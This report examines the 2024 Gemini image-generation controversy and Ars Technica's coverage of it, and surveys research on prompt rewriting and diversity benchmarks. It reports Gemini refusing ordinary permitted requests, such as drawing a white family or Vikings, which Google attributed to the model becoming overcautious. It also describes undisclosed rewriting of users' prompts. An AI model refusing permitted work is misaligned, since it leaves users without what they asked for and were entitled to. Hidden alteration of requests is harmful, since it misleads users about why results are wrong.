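# Ars Technica's Coverage of the 2024 Google Gemini Image Generation Controversy

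## What happened in February 2024, and what did Ars Technica report?

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew people of color when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or the American Founding Fathers, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Google admitted the errors on 21 February, stopped Gemini from making any images of people the next day, and did not allow them again until late August. The technology site Ars Technica covered the episode on the day of the pause. It attributed the failure to safety measures that overcorrected for bias and to hidden prompt rewriting, in which Google's software changed users' requests without showing them the changes.

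Ars Technica is an American website that covers gadgets, gaming, science and policy. Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded it in 1998. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Wired*, bought it in 2008 and still owns it.

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large sets of captioned pictures. Because the model returns whatever best fits the prompt, it tends to exaggerate stereotypes that are common in the training pictures. Adi Robertson's Verge article, *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, cites a Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all of them men. Developers try to limit such results with guardrails, which are measures added to a model or product to prevent unwanted outputs. These range from a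 filter that blocks the names of real people to an adjustment that makes the people in a set of pictures more varied.

### The launch

Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024. According to Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), the feature was free, worked in English in most countries and ran on Imagen 2, a text-to-image model that Google had introduced in December.

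One sample prompt in the announcement was for a realistic photo of a person looking off camera at sunset. It did not specify the person's sex or race, and the picture Google published showed a male model. Such a prompt is underspecified, meaning it leaves out a trait that the picture has to show, so the system has to choose. Much of the controversy three weeks later concerned how Gemini made these choices. The rest arose because Gemini also made them for some prompts where the historical record already determined the trait.

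At launch, Google's *Bard's latest updates* listed technical measures and work on the training data to limit violent, offensive or sexually explicit pictures, filters against images of named people, and an invisible watermark to mark each picture as AI-made. A companion post about the model, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, also reported extensive adversarial testing and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into bad outputs. None of the three launch posts mentions a measure to vary the race or sex of the people in the pictures; the closest is a promise of "wide-ranging visuals."

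### The images that spread

Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Fortune's Chris Morris (2024) dates the start of the outcry to Wednesday 21 February. But Robertson, writing that same day, described several days of posts, so the complaints must have begun a little earlier.

An early complaint came from a former Google employee, who wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He showed the results of requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman" and "generate a picture of an American woman," which appeared to contain only or almost only people of color. Other accounts, many of them on the political right, then asked for historical figures and groups, and Vikings were a popular choice. They posted images of Founding Fathers who were not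 white, and soon many other examples. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* mentions a female pope, and gay couples in response to requests for straight ones.

Screenshots on social media are weak evidence on their own, because people choose which ones to post and readers can't see what else the user typed before. Quartz wrote only that users had posted scenes "that they say it generated." Reporters' own tests are therefore important. On 21 February, Robertson asked Gemini for a US senator from the 1800s, and it returned what it promoted as "diverse" results, including what looked like Black and Native American women. The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922. A colleague using the mobile app asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got illustrations of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

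Robertson could not reproduce some of the viral results. When she asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini produced groups made up almost entirely of white men in wigs. The pictures she got for "an American woman" included two women who looked white. The earlier screenshots may still have been genuine, because image models give different pictures on different tries and Google may already have begun to change the product that day. Her results show that a prompt could go wrong for one user and come out right for another a few hours later.

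The other main complaint was that Gemini refused some requests. One X user, whose screenshot appears in Fox Business' *Google to pause Gemini image generation*, found that Gemini was "unable" to draw a white family but would draw a Black one. Fox ran several tests and reported that white people seemed to be the only racial group Gemini would not show. Robertson found that Gemini, on a desktop computer, also refused to show her German soldiers or officials from the Nazi period, or an American president from the 1800s. It refused a colleague's request for Vikings too. She thought Gemini was simply refusing some tasks "for now," which leaves open whether the refusals were part of the original fault or a hasty fix for it.

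### The statement, the pause and the Ars headline

Google first responded publicly on the afternoon of 21 February, in a post on X. The company acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said it was working to improve them immediately. It defended Gemini's generation of a wide range of people as generally good, because people around the world use it, but said "it's missing the mark here." Google did not identify any particular picture as an error.

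In a post on X that Morris quotes, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google designs its image generation to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. He wrote that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that Google would tune the system further to allow for that. Krawczyk had thus confirmed by 22 February that the variety was deliberate, but he did not explain how Google had produced it.

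On Thursday 22 February, Google announced that it would stop generating images of people for now and release an improved version "soon." The pause covered only pictures of people, though several headlines described a shutdown of the whole image tool. 9to5Google, a news site that follows the company, reported that a request for a person now loaded for a few seconds and then showed a message that Google was working to improve the feature and expected it to return soon.

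Ars Technica published its main article on the same day, under the headline *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*. The article's text was not available, so this report relies on its headline, its date and a short description of its argument.

That line makes three claims. "Diversity prompts" means that Google's system changed or added to what users typed in order to diversify the people in the pictures. "Hidden" means that users could not see the change. "Lead to" means that the altered prompts caused the outcry by producing the inaccurate images. Each claim can be true or false separately. For instance, Google might have altered prompts openly, or it might have altered them secretly while the inaccurate images of Vikings and senators came from somewhere else in the system.

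In their posts, Google and Krawczyk effectively admitted that the company had aimed for variety, but neither described the method. A developer can get more varied pictures by training the image model differently or by changing the prompt before it reaches the model. Ars attributed the variety to a changed prompt in its headline, a day before Google published any explanation of its own.

Ars's other explanation, overcorrection, was already common by then. Robertson had raised it as a possibility on 21 February, and Quartz reported on 22 February that critics were asking the same question. Overcorrection is harder to disprove than the claim about hidden prompts, because it describes a result (a remedy for one bias that produces errors in the opposite direction) that almost any mechanism could cause. The claim about hidden prompts is more specific, so evidence about how Gemini worked could disprove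 it.

### Raghavan's two causes

Google published a fuller explanation on Friday 23 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, began by limiting the problem to the Gemini app, which he said was separate from Google Search and the underlying AI models. He added that the app's image feature was built on Imagen 2.

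He then explained what Google had wanted. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want a range of people and probably does not want only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should get exactly that.

Two things had gone wrong, by his account:

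- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range."
- Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended." It refused to answer certain prompts entirely, because it wrongly interpreted some very anodyne ones as sensitive.

Together, Raghavan wrote, these led the model to overcompensate in some cases and to be over-conservative in others.

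Raghavan's two causes fit most of the reported examples, but they may have been less separate than he presented them. The senators and the 1943 soldiers are what one would expect from tuning that took no account of history. The refusal to draw a white family looks like excessive caution, but Gemini did draw a Black family, which a model that was merely overcautious about race should also have refused. Fox Business also quotes a reply that focusing solely on white people "risks perpetuating that imbalance," which sounds less like general caution than like the concern for representation behind the tuning.

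The "American woman" pictures are harder to classify because they contain no historical error and Gemini did not refuse the request. By Raghavan's standard, the prompt should return a range of people, and critics complained that the range mostly left out white women. Robertson noted at the time that there is no obviously correct way to represent a real, diverse population in a handful of invented portraits.

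Raghavan did not say when the excess caution began, although the feature had been public for only three weeks, or what change had caused it. "Tuning" can mean further training of a model or any adjustment to a product, and he never wrote in the post that Google had altered users' prompts. The post therefore supports Ars's headline in that a deliberate push for diversity produced the false pictures, but it does not confirm the hidden prompts or the mechanism. He also wrote that hallucinations, in which an AI system gets things wrong, are a known problem with all large language models. This fits poorly with his own explanation, since Google had meant to show a range of people and its error was in where it applied that aim.

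He wrote that Google would significantly improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. He declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results.

### Pichai's memo and the return of people images

By the following week, users were also complaining about Gemini's text answers. They had circulated one that seemed to equate Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. On the evening of Tuesday 27 February, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to his staff about both the images and the text. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) published the memo in full, and Google confirmed it was genuine.

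Pichai admitted that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and "shown bias." He called this completely unacceptable and wrote that "we got it wrong." This went further than Raghavan, who had called the images inaccurate, offensive, embarrassing and wrong but had not used the word "bias." Pichai did not explain the causes, though. He said that teams were working around the clock and already saw substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts, and he promised to review what had happened and fix it at scale.

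Pichai promised structural changes, revised guidelines for Google's products and a better process for launching them, along with technical recommendations and "robust evals and red-teaming." Evals, short for evaluations, are systematic tests of how a model performs. The memo has no detail on any of these items, and "structural changes" could mean almost anything in a company of Google's size. The promises about launches and testing are more telling, because Google had reported extensive red teaming of Imagen 2 when it launched the feature, which it said was meant to find harmful and problematic content. Pichai did not say whether those tests left out ordinary requests for historical people, or included them but the results did not delay the launch.

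Google had said on 22 February that the generation of people would return "soon", but it resumed six months later, in late August, as Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported on the 28th. Ars Technica covered the return under the headline *Google AI reintroduces human image generation after historical accuracy outcry*, which still mentions the outcry over accuracy but no longer mentions the hidden prompts.

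## How does hidden prompt rewriting work, and did Gemini use it?

Prompt rewriting is a routine step in many image generators, and most of it has nothing to do with race or sex. People tend to type a few words, but image models do better with a detailed description, so developers use a language model to add the detail. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 for a banana. Before drawing it, the system expanded the request into several sentences about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, with a glossy texture and a natural curve.

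The process has four steps:

1. The user types a prompt.
2. A rewriter changes or expands it. The rewriter can be a fixed rule that adds words from a list, or a language model that follows a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the developer.
3. The image model receives the rewritten prompt and draws a picture from it.
4. The user gets the picture, often without the text that produced it.

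Developers use the second step for several purposes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and the company's measures against them, includes a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. The system changed his name to "a political leader" so that the picture would not show a real person. A diversity instruction works at the same step. The prompt "a firefighter" leaves race and sex open, so the image model determines them unless the rewriter adds them to the prompt.

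### One rule, two prompts

Suppose a developer writes a rule that if a prompt asks for a person and does not name a race or sex, the software makes four copies of the prompt and adds a different description to each. The table applies this rule to two prompts. The example is invented and does not come from a leaked Gemini prompt.

| | "a firefighter" | "a German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt ask for a person? | Yes | Yes |
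| Does it name a race or sex? | No | No |
| Words the rule adds | "Black woman," "white man," "Asian man," "Hispanic woman" | "Black woman," "white man," "Asian man," "Hispanic woman" |
| Pictures | Four believable firefighters | One believable soldier and three historical errors |

The rule improves the results for the firefighter prompt, because without it all four pictures might have shown white men. But it makes the results for the soldier prompt less accurate. "German" and "1943" are not words for a race or a sex, so the rule treats both as unspecified, even though together the words imply a white man almost as strongly as "white man" would.

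The image model correctly draws what the rewritten prompt describes, an Asian man who is a German soldier in 1943. A better image model would not help, since it would only follow the faulty prompt more closely. The developer would have to add a third check, for whether the setting already determines who would have been there. That check is much harder to write than the other two because no list of words covers it. A language model with some knowledge of history could make the judgment if instructed to.

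### What OpenAI did first

OpenAI used a diversity measure of this kind well before Gemini could generate images. An article from the Australian Academy of the Humanities cites a finding that DALL·E 2, OpenAI's earlier model, produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director." In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the model's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example.

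In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on. OpenAI did not publish the two underlying rates, which could have been, for example, 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%.

OpenAI also did not explain how the technique worked. An experiment posted on 18 July, the day of the announcement, suggested that the company was changing users' prompts rather than retraining the model. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells." The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman," "black" and "Asian." If OpenAI's software was adding words to the end of the prompt, the image model would have treated them as the text for the sign. Baio concluded that the company was adding such keywords to some prompts,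 though not all. Offert and Phan complain that the technique "did not fix the model but the user."

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI used a language model, ChatGPT, to rewrite prompts and described the process publicly. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. This rewriting applied only to "ungrounded" prompts, meaning those that lacked specific detail.

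The company acknowledged that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt, introduce biases or fail to match what the user wanted. Early versions also had a problem with "over-grounding," in which the rewriter added details that a prompt did not need. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to the potato citizens of a palace made of golden potatoes, with tiny potato kings. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man.

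Four months before Google launched its feature, a competitor had published a warning that a prompt rewriter can add people to pictures where they don't belong. But the warning did not mention history, and its example of a Filipino man in a potato kingdom was inoffensive.

OpenAI also compared how closely six versions of the system followed the behavior it wanted. The versions differed in whether OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT's system prompt and whether a second language model then rewrote the image prompt again.

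| Second rewriter | Untuned system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version released) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that the released system handled 64% of prompts correctly. Tuning the system prompt alone added about 3 points, while a second rewriter added 10 to 13. Although a version with a second rewriter came closer to OpenAI's own standard, the company released a simpler, faster version without one, citing a trade-off between speed, performance and user experience.

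The released system was also erratic. When Baum and Villasenor tested it in March and April 2024, it rewrote "a group of rich people" into a prompt that began with "a diverse group," and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they dropped "a group of," the rewritten prompt typically did not mention diversity. For "a successful person," all 20 pictures showed what looked like a young white man, and none of the 20 rewritten prompts specified an ethnicity, gender or age.

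A system can add diversity to one prompt and leave a nearly identical one alone, so a Gemini image that matches what the user expected does not show that Gemini never rewrote prompts.

### The evidence on Gemini

Google has given no comparable account of how Gemini handled prompts. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning," and the company declined to answer The Washington Post's questions during the outcry. The evidence for prompt rewriting therefore comes from outsiders, anonymous insiders and the pictures Gemini produced.

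Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team who was then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the Post two possible explanations. One was that Google added terms to prompts "under-the-hood," so that "portrait of a chef" might become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous." The software might choose terms at random and add several at once. The other was that Gemini ranked images by skin tone, placing darker skin higher. It might generate ten pictures and display only the top four. Both processes would happen after training, without the user seeing them.

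The viral pictures fit added prompt terms better than ranking by skin tone. The Post describes one post with four pictures generated from a request for a Founding Father: a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin. Ranking can only promote pictures the model has already generated, and a model trained on ordinary images of the Founding Fathers would seldom generate one in a headdress unless the prompt specified it. Almost every picture also shows a different group, which looks more like the result of a list of terms than of sorting by skin tone. This argument is limited because the post came from an account with a political purpose, and Google could have used both methods.

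Shortly before the pause, a Post reporter tried six everyday prompts, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini produced white people for them. So whatever Google was doing, it did not remove white people from every picture. Adding randomly chosen terms to prompts would give mixed results of this kind. But Google was already working on a fix, so the reporter may have tested an altered version.

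*Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, was less tentative, reporting as fact that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make its images more diverse. It gave two reasons why a company might do this: it is unclear whom a global chatbot's users expect to see, and the training data reflects the biases of the culture that produced it. Platformer gave no source for its claim about the rewriting. However, its founder, Casey Newton, had just interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, for *Hard Fork*, a podcast Newton co-hosts. They recorded the interview on the Wednesday, a day before the pause, and Platformer advertised it as covering "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity."

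The report is more than a guess, because Newton had questioned one of the few people who would know. But the phrase is Newton's description of the interview, not an admission by Hassabis. Hassabis's public remarks in Barcelona the following week were vaguer. In Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024), he says that Google wanted to show a "universal range of possibilities" and that this "well-intended feature" was applied "too bluntly." Mobile World Live, a trade publication that covered the same talk, reports that he connected the bluntness with historical figures in particular. "Too bluntly" describes the soldier in the table above very well, but it would also describe an image model that Google had retrained carelessly.

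Platformer also blamed the rewriting for Gemini's refusals to draw white people. That is harder to accept, because adding terms to a prompt produces an unwanted picture rather than a refusal, and Raghavan attributed the refusals separately to excessive caution. Still, the same component could have produced both the rewriting and the refusals. In OpenAI's system, the language model that writes the prompts can also decline to write one.

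*Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) describes a small test of ImageFX, another Google tool that ran on the same image model, Imagen 2. The site's AI editor gave ImageFX prompts about people in medieval England, and the pictures were historically accurate. If the same model drew medieval England correctly in ImageFX and wrongly in Gemini, the error probably came from something Gemini did outside the model. Raghavan also confined the problem to the Gemini app.

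One reporter's informal test is weak evidence, and the two products may have used different versions of Imagen 2. The test also can't distinguish the effects of added terms from those of ranking, since both happen outside the image model. Tom's Guide described Gemini's diversity instructions as likely but "not confirmed by Google."

The most detailed account comes from the most partisan source. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, drew on anonymous Google employees for an article in Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to the company's diversity policies. He describes the following sequence:

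- Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model, which exists only to rewrite prompts.
- The smaller model turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, among them an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench.
- The image model checks these prompts against Google's safety rules, draws the pictures, checks them again and returns them.

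By his account, Google had trained the rewriter on examples from a third language model, which worked from a several-page "preamble" on diversity. The training used LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Solana's hostility is a reason to discount his judgments about motive, but it matters less for his technical description, which is plausible. The small, specially trained rewriter he describes resembles the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that scored best in OpenAI's comparison. His description would also explain Google's wording, because Raghavan could accurately call training a model to rewrite prompts "tuning" without mentioning prompts. Neither Google nor a second source has confirmed the sequence.

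### What Google confirmed, and what was hidden

Hassabis and Raghavan both confirmed that Google aimed for diversity and applied this aim carelessly to historical pictures. Ars Technica's headline refers to "prompts", but neither man confirmed that Google pursued the aim by changing them. That is a strong inference, because Newton's report, the ImageFX test, Solana's sources and OpenAI's precedent all support it, and Mitchell independently thought of the same mechanism. Evidence that Google had instead trained a special version of Imagen 2 for Gemini would overturn it, but nobody has produced any.

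Prompt rewriting can be hidden because a company never disclosed it, or because users can't see how it changes their own requests. OpenAI's 2022 technique was hidden mostly in the second sense. The company announced that it was intervening and why, but Baio needed a trick to find the added words. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI also disclosed the method, and users could read the rewritten prompts. Newton noticed ChatGPT editing his prompts, and Baum and Villasenor published their rewritten prompts in full.

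If Gemini rewrote prompts, it did so with less disclosure than either. Google did not describe the practice at launch or after the pause. Gemini sometimes labeled its pictures "diverse," but users could not tell from this which words, if any, the software had added.

Publishing the method, for example in a system card, would have told users that the software may change prompts, but not whether it had changed theirs. A user who can't see the rewritten prompt can't tell whether her own wording, the added words or the image model made a picture look wrong, so she doesn't know what to correct. If Gemini had displayed the rewritten prompt beside each picture, a user who asked for a German soldier in 1943 could have seen the added words and asked for the picture again without them.

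## Can an image generator add diversity without falsifying history?

If overcorrection caused Gemini's historical errors, a diversity instruction should make other image generators less accurate about history too. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not include Gemini because Google had disabled its generation of images of people. They measured demographic factuality, which is how closely the people in an image match the known race and sex of the participants in a historical event.

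### One added phrase

The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. The language model GPT-4o generated the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label who had been there. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each case, the researchers asked for a picture of representative participants with their faces visible. They then repeated the request, adding either an instruction to show people "from diverse racial groups" or a statement that people of any race or skin color could fill the role. A face classifier sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups.

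Their measure of involved-group accuracy compares the groups in the picture with the groups in the historical record:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) ÷ 7

The signers of the Declaration of Independence were all white, so a picture of white men only would score 7 out of 7. Adding a Black man and an East Asian man would lower the score to 5 out of 7, or 71%, because the classifier would find two groups that were not among the signers. A picture of Black men only would also score 71%, with one group missing and one wrongly added. The measure therefore can't distinguish between adding people to history and replacing them. It is also lenient, since including or excluding each group by coin toss would score 50% on average.

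The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race. Where there are two figures, they are for the two diversity instructions. The last column gives the average number of racial groups per picture beyond those in the record, converted from the researchers' diversity measure.

| What DALL·E 3 received | Involved-group accuracy | Surplus racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| The historical prompt alone | 64.90% | 1.3 |
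| Prompt and diversity instruction | 56.63%, 56.39% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| The same, after a language model reasoned step by step | 64.81%, 62.92% | 1.5, 1.6 |
| The same, after a language model recalled the facts | 66.09%, 60.89% | 1.5, 1.8 |
| The same, after a language model read retrieved facts | 68.55%, 69.46% | 1.0, 1.0 |

Either instruction lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Only the prompt's wording had changed, so the instruction must have caused the drop. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell, by 3 to 5 points from 63.70%. This is good evidence that a diversity instruction is enough to produce errors like Gemini's, though it can't show that Google used one.

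Accuracy was already low with the prompt alone, before the added phrase could cause any overcorrection. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may be part of the reason, since it could have diversified some of DALL·E 3's pictures before the researchers added anything. But Stable Diffusion, which they ran directly, started from almost the same accuracy. The classifier may also have contributed, because misreading one face in a picture with many is enough to add a racial group that isn't there.

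In their summary, Wan and colleagues report a more dramatic figure, saying the instructions increased the divergence from real levels of diversity by 181.66% on average. That figure is the average of increases of about 57% for race and 307% for sex in DALL·E 3. One row of the results for sex is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so the results for race are safer to rely on.

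### Giving the model the facts

The last three rows of the table show the results of testing a possible remedy. Before DALL·E 3 generated an image, a language model generated reasoning about who had taken part in the event and added the conclusion to the prompt. The invented rule for the German soldier did not include this check.

Asking the language model to reason step by step recovered most of the lost accuracy on race. In some cases, however, the model correctly inferred that only men had been present, then planned how to add women anyway because it had been instructed to add diversity. A developer therefore has to tell the rewriter whether historical accuracy or diversity takes priority, as well as give it access to history.

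Retrieved facts worked best, raising accuracy above that of the original prompt even with the diversity instruction still in place. However, the test favored this method because the researchers retrieved the facts from Wikipedia with the same queries they had used to label the cases. The language model therefore received much the same material that the labels were based on, whereas a product would have to find the right page for whatever its users typed. Even with this advantage, accuracy stayed below 70%, so a good prompt did not guarantee an accurate picture.

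### Too much diversity and too little

DoFaiR covers only historical events, so a model could do well on it by never adding diversity. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark that penalizes models both for failing to add diversity where it fits and for adding it where it doesn't. Of its 60 subjects, 20 leave race and sex open, such as "farmer" and "CEO"; 20 have a fixed sex, such as "pope" and "nun"; and 20 have a fixed race, such as "viking" and "samurai." The researchers generated 100 images of each subject with every model and had another AI model classify the people in them.

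They scored the results with two standard measures:

- Precision is the share of the groups in the pictures that belong there. If a model draws Vikings from three racial groups and only one is correct, its precision is one third. Low precision means over-diversification.
- Recall is the share of the groups that could appear and do. If farmers could come from any of four racial groups and the model draws only one, its recall is one quarter. Low recall means under-diversification.

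Nearly all the models, including DALL·E 3, several versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen 3, had high precision but weak recall. They drew a narrow range of people for subjects that left race and sex open. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, had the highest recall of the existing models but was more likely to add people who did not belong. It also had the best combined score, because that score weighs both errors equally. Someone who considers inaccurate images worse than a lack of diversity would rank the models differently.

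The researchers then tried three ways of diversifying Stable Diffusion 3.5. The crudest pushed pictures toward a random sex or race regardless of the prompt, which increased diversity but also produced people whose sex or race did not fit the subject. The other two first asked a language model several times which traits could vary for each subject and took the majority answer. One used that answer to steer the image model during generation, and the other wrote it into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt had the highest precision, recall and combined score.

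So prompt rewriting, the method that Ars Technica blamed, was also the best remedy in this test. Its success depends on whether the rewriter takes the subject into account before adding a trait. Google's stated aim was compatible with accurate history, at least for subjects like these.

DivBench is a small test, though, and some of its labels are questionable. It lists "wehrmacht soldier" as a subject with a fixed sex, so it checks for women in German uniform but apparently not for Black and Asian soldiers, whose images caused the outcry. It also gives "olympic medal winner" a fixed race, which makes little sense.

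The paper also makes two mistakes about Gemini. It dates the pause to 23 February 2024, a day late, and attributes the pictures to Imagen 3 instead of Imagen 2. The second mistake could mislead a reader, because Imagen 3 rarely over-diversified in the paper's test. Google used Imagen 3 when it let Gemini generate images of people again, so that result doesn't contradict the reports from February.

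### History without a diversity instruction

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) give reason to doubt that a developer who cares about history should leave the image model unchanged. They generated 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]." The prompts covered 100 activities, such as farming and listening to music, in ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, and did not ask for diversity.

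The models generally showed too many white people, especially in the earlier centuries. One model, FLUX.1, also drew too many men cooking in periods when most cooks were probably women. But the models also erred in the other direction, with sudden jumps in the number of people of color in scenes of religion and agriculture. The researchers suspect that the models were repeating associations from their training data. The models also put headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s, which suggests that a date in the prompt often has only a weak effect on the picture.

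The demographic findings depend on an uncertain baseline. No records exist of the race of everyone who farmed or cooked in a given century, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate plausible proportions. They could check these against real statistics only for sex and continent, in three fields of activity, where GPT-4o was off by 4.64 percentage points on average. They describe the estimates as a reference point, not a substitute for historical records.

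The missing records also limit any remedy. A rewriter can look up who signed the Declaration of Independence, but "a person cooking in the 18th century" has no single correct answer, and the prompt doesn't name a country. Some cases that seem fixed are also debatable. DivBench gives "roman legionary" a fixed race, although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria as well as Italy. In cases like these, a developer has to choose what range of people to show, and a user may reasonably object to the choice.

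### People return to Gemini

When Google restored images of people in August 2024, it did not say how it had dealt with this problem. Google's *New in Gemini* announced Imagen 3 for all users but said that only paying subscribers would be able to generate images of people, in an early version starting in English. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red teaming and "clear product principles." None of the post's sample prompts was for an image of a person.

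According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, Google said Imagen 3 had guardrails against overcorrecting for diversity, but Google's post does not contain that claim. The post mentions "built-in safeguards" without describing them, and it lists limits only on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

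One of these limits may still have affected historical pictures. According to Dexerto's *Google brings back controversial AI image generation tool after backlash*, the ban on identifiable people also covered "certain queries that could lead to outputs of prominent people." A request for the Founding Fathers might well be such a query, and refusing it would prevent accurate pictures as well as false ones.

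Google widened access slowly. In early November, Android Authority (2024) found that a free account still could not generate even an image of two random people dancing. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* later reported that the restriction was lifting. The delay gave Google time to learn from a smaller group of users, which it had not done in February. The company has not published what it learned.

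### The default person in 2026

Two audits from 2026 suggest that Google's image models now have the opposite tendency. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four prompts that didn't specify race, sex, age or occupation: "a human being," "a person," "an individual" and "someone," each followed by "photorealistic." He generated 400 images per prompt with each model, for a total of 3,200.

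A face classifier labeled 96.4% of the people white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT Image). In Gemini's 1,600 pictures, it labeled 42 people Latino, 23 Middle Eastern, and none Black or Asian. Of the people in Gemini's pictures, 93.7% looked like women, whereas 70.6% of those in GPT Image's looked like men.

The racial labels may hide some variety. Balestri also measured skin tone on a six-step scale from very pale to very dark. For "a person," about 71% of Gemini's pictures fell on the third step or darker, compared with about 6% of GPT Image's. He attributes part of the difference to make-up and warm lighting, which were common in Gemini's many pictures of women. The classifier may also have labeled some people white whom a human viewer would not. Still, faulty labels alone can't easily explain finding zero Black faces in 1,600 pictures.

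In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used more specific prompts and compared the results with the US census. Each prompt asked for a person with one of 50 occupations, from one of 50 places or with one of 50 surnames, and Google's Imagen 4 Fast and two other models each generated 100 images per prompt. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in the pictures of occupations. Only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone classified as Black. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, its pictures fell short of the census share. Its pictures of "a person from Baltimore" showed a far higher share of white people than the census.

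For each prompt, the researchers also calculated the share of pictures that would have to change racial category to match the US census. The average was 31.2% for Imagen 4 Fast, 31.0% for Flux Schnell and 45.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Stable Diffusion did worst partly because it drew so many Asian people, which would have brought it closer to the world population. The US census is the wrong target for a product with users around the world, as Google had described Gemini, and a model can look biased or balanced depending on which population it is compared with.

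This study was meant to try out an auditing method, not to rank the models, and the team chose cheap, fast versions of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the race of the people in the pictures. It agreed with two human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, except on Hispanic people, where the labels were unreliable.

Gemini's image model may have gone back to drawing white people because Google removed the diversity instruction after February 2024, but the audits are not enough to establish this. Nobody ran the same prompts on Gemini before the pause, and Google has since replaced the image model more than once. Different training data could have had the same effect as deleting the instruction. Balestri also reached the image model through Google's developer interface, which may bypass instructions that apply only in the Gemini app, where Google had located the fault in 2024.

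Balestri suggests instead that the many women in Gemini's pictures could be an overcorrection for male bias in the training data. This is a guess, because he tested the models only from the outside. If he is right, Google overcorrected for sex while doing little about race.

Another audit shows that image generators don't have to default to white people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that Wan2.1, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced a much more globally balanced range of people without any special technique for combinations of race and gender. That study did not establish which training decisions caused the difference either.

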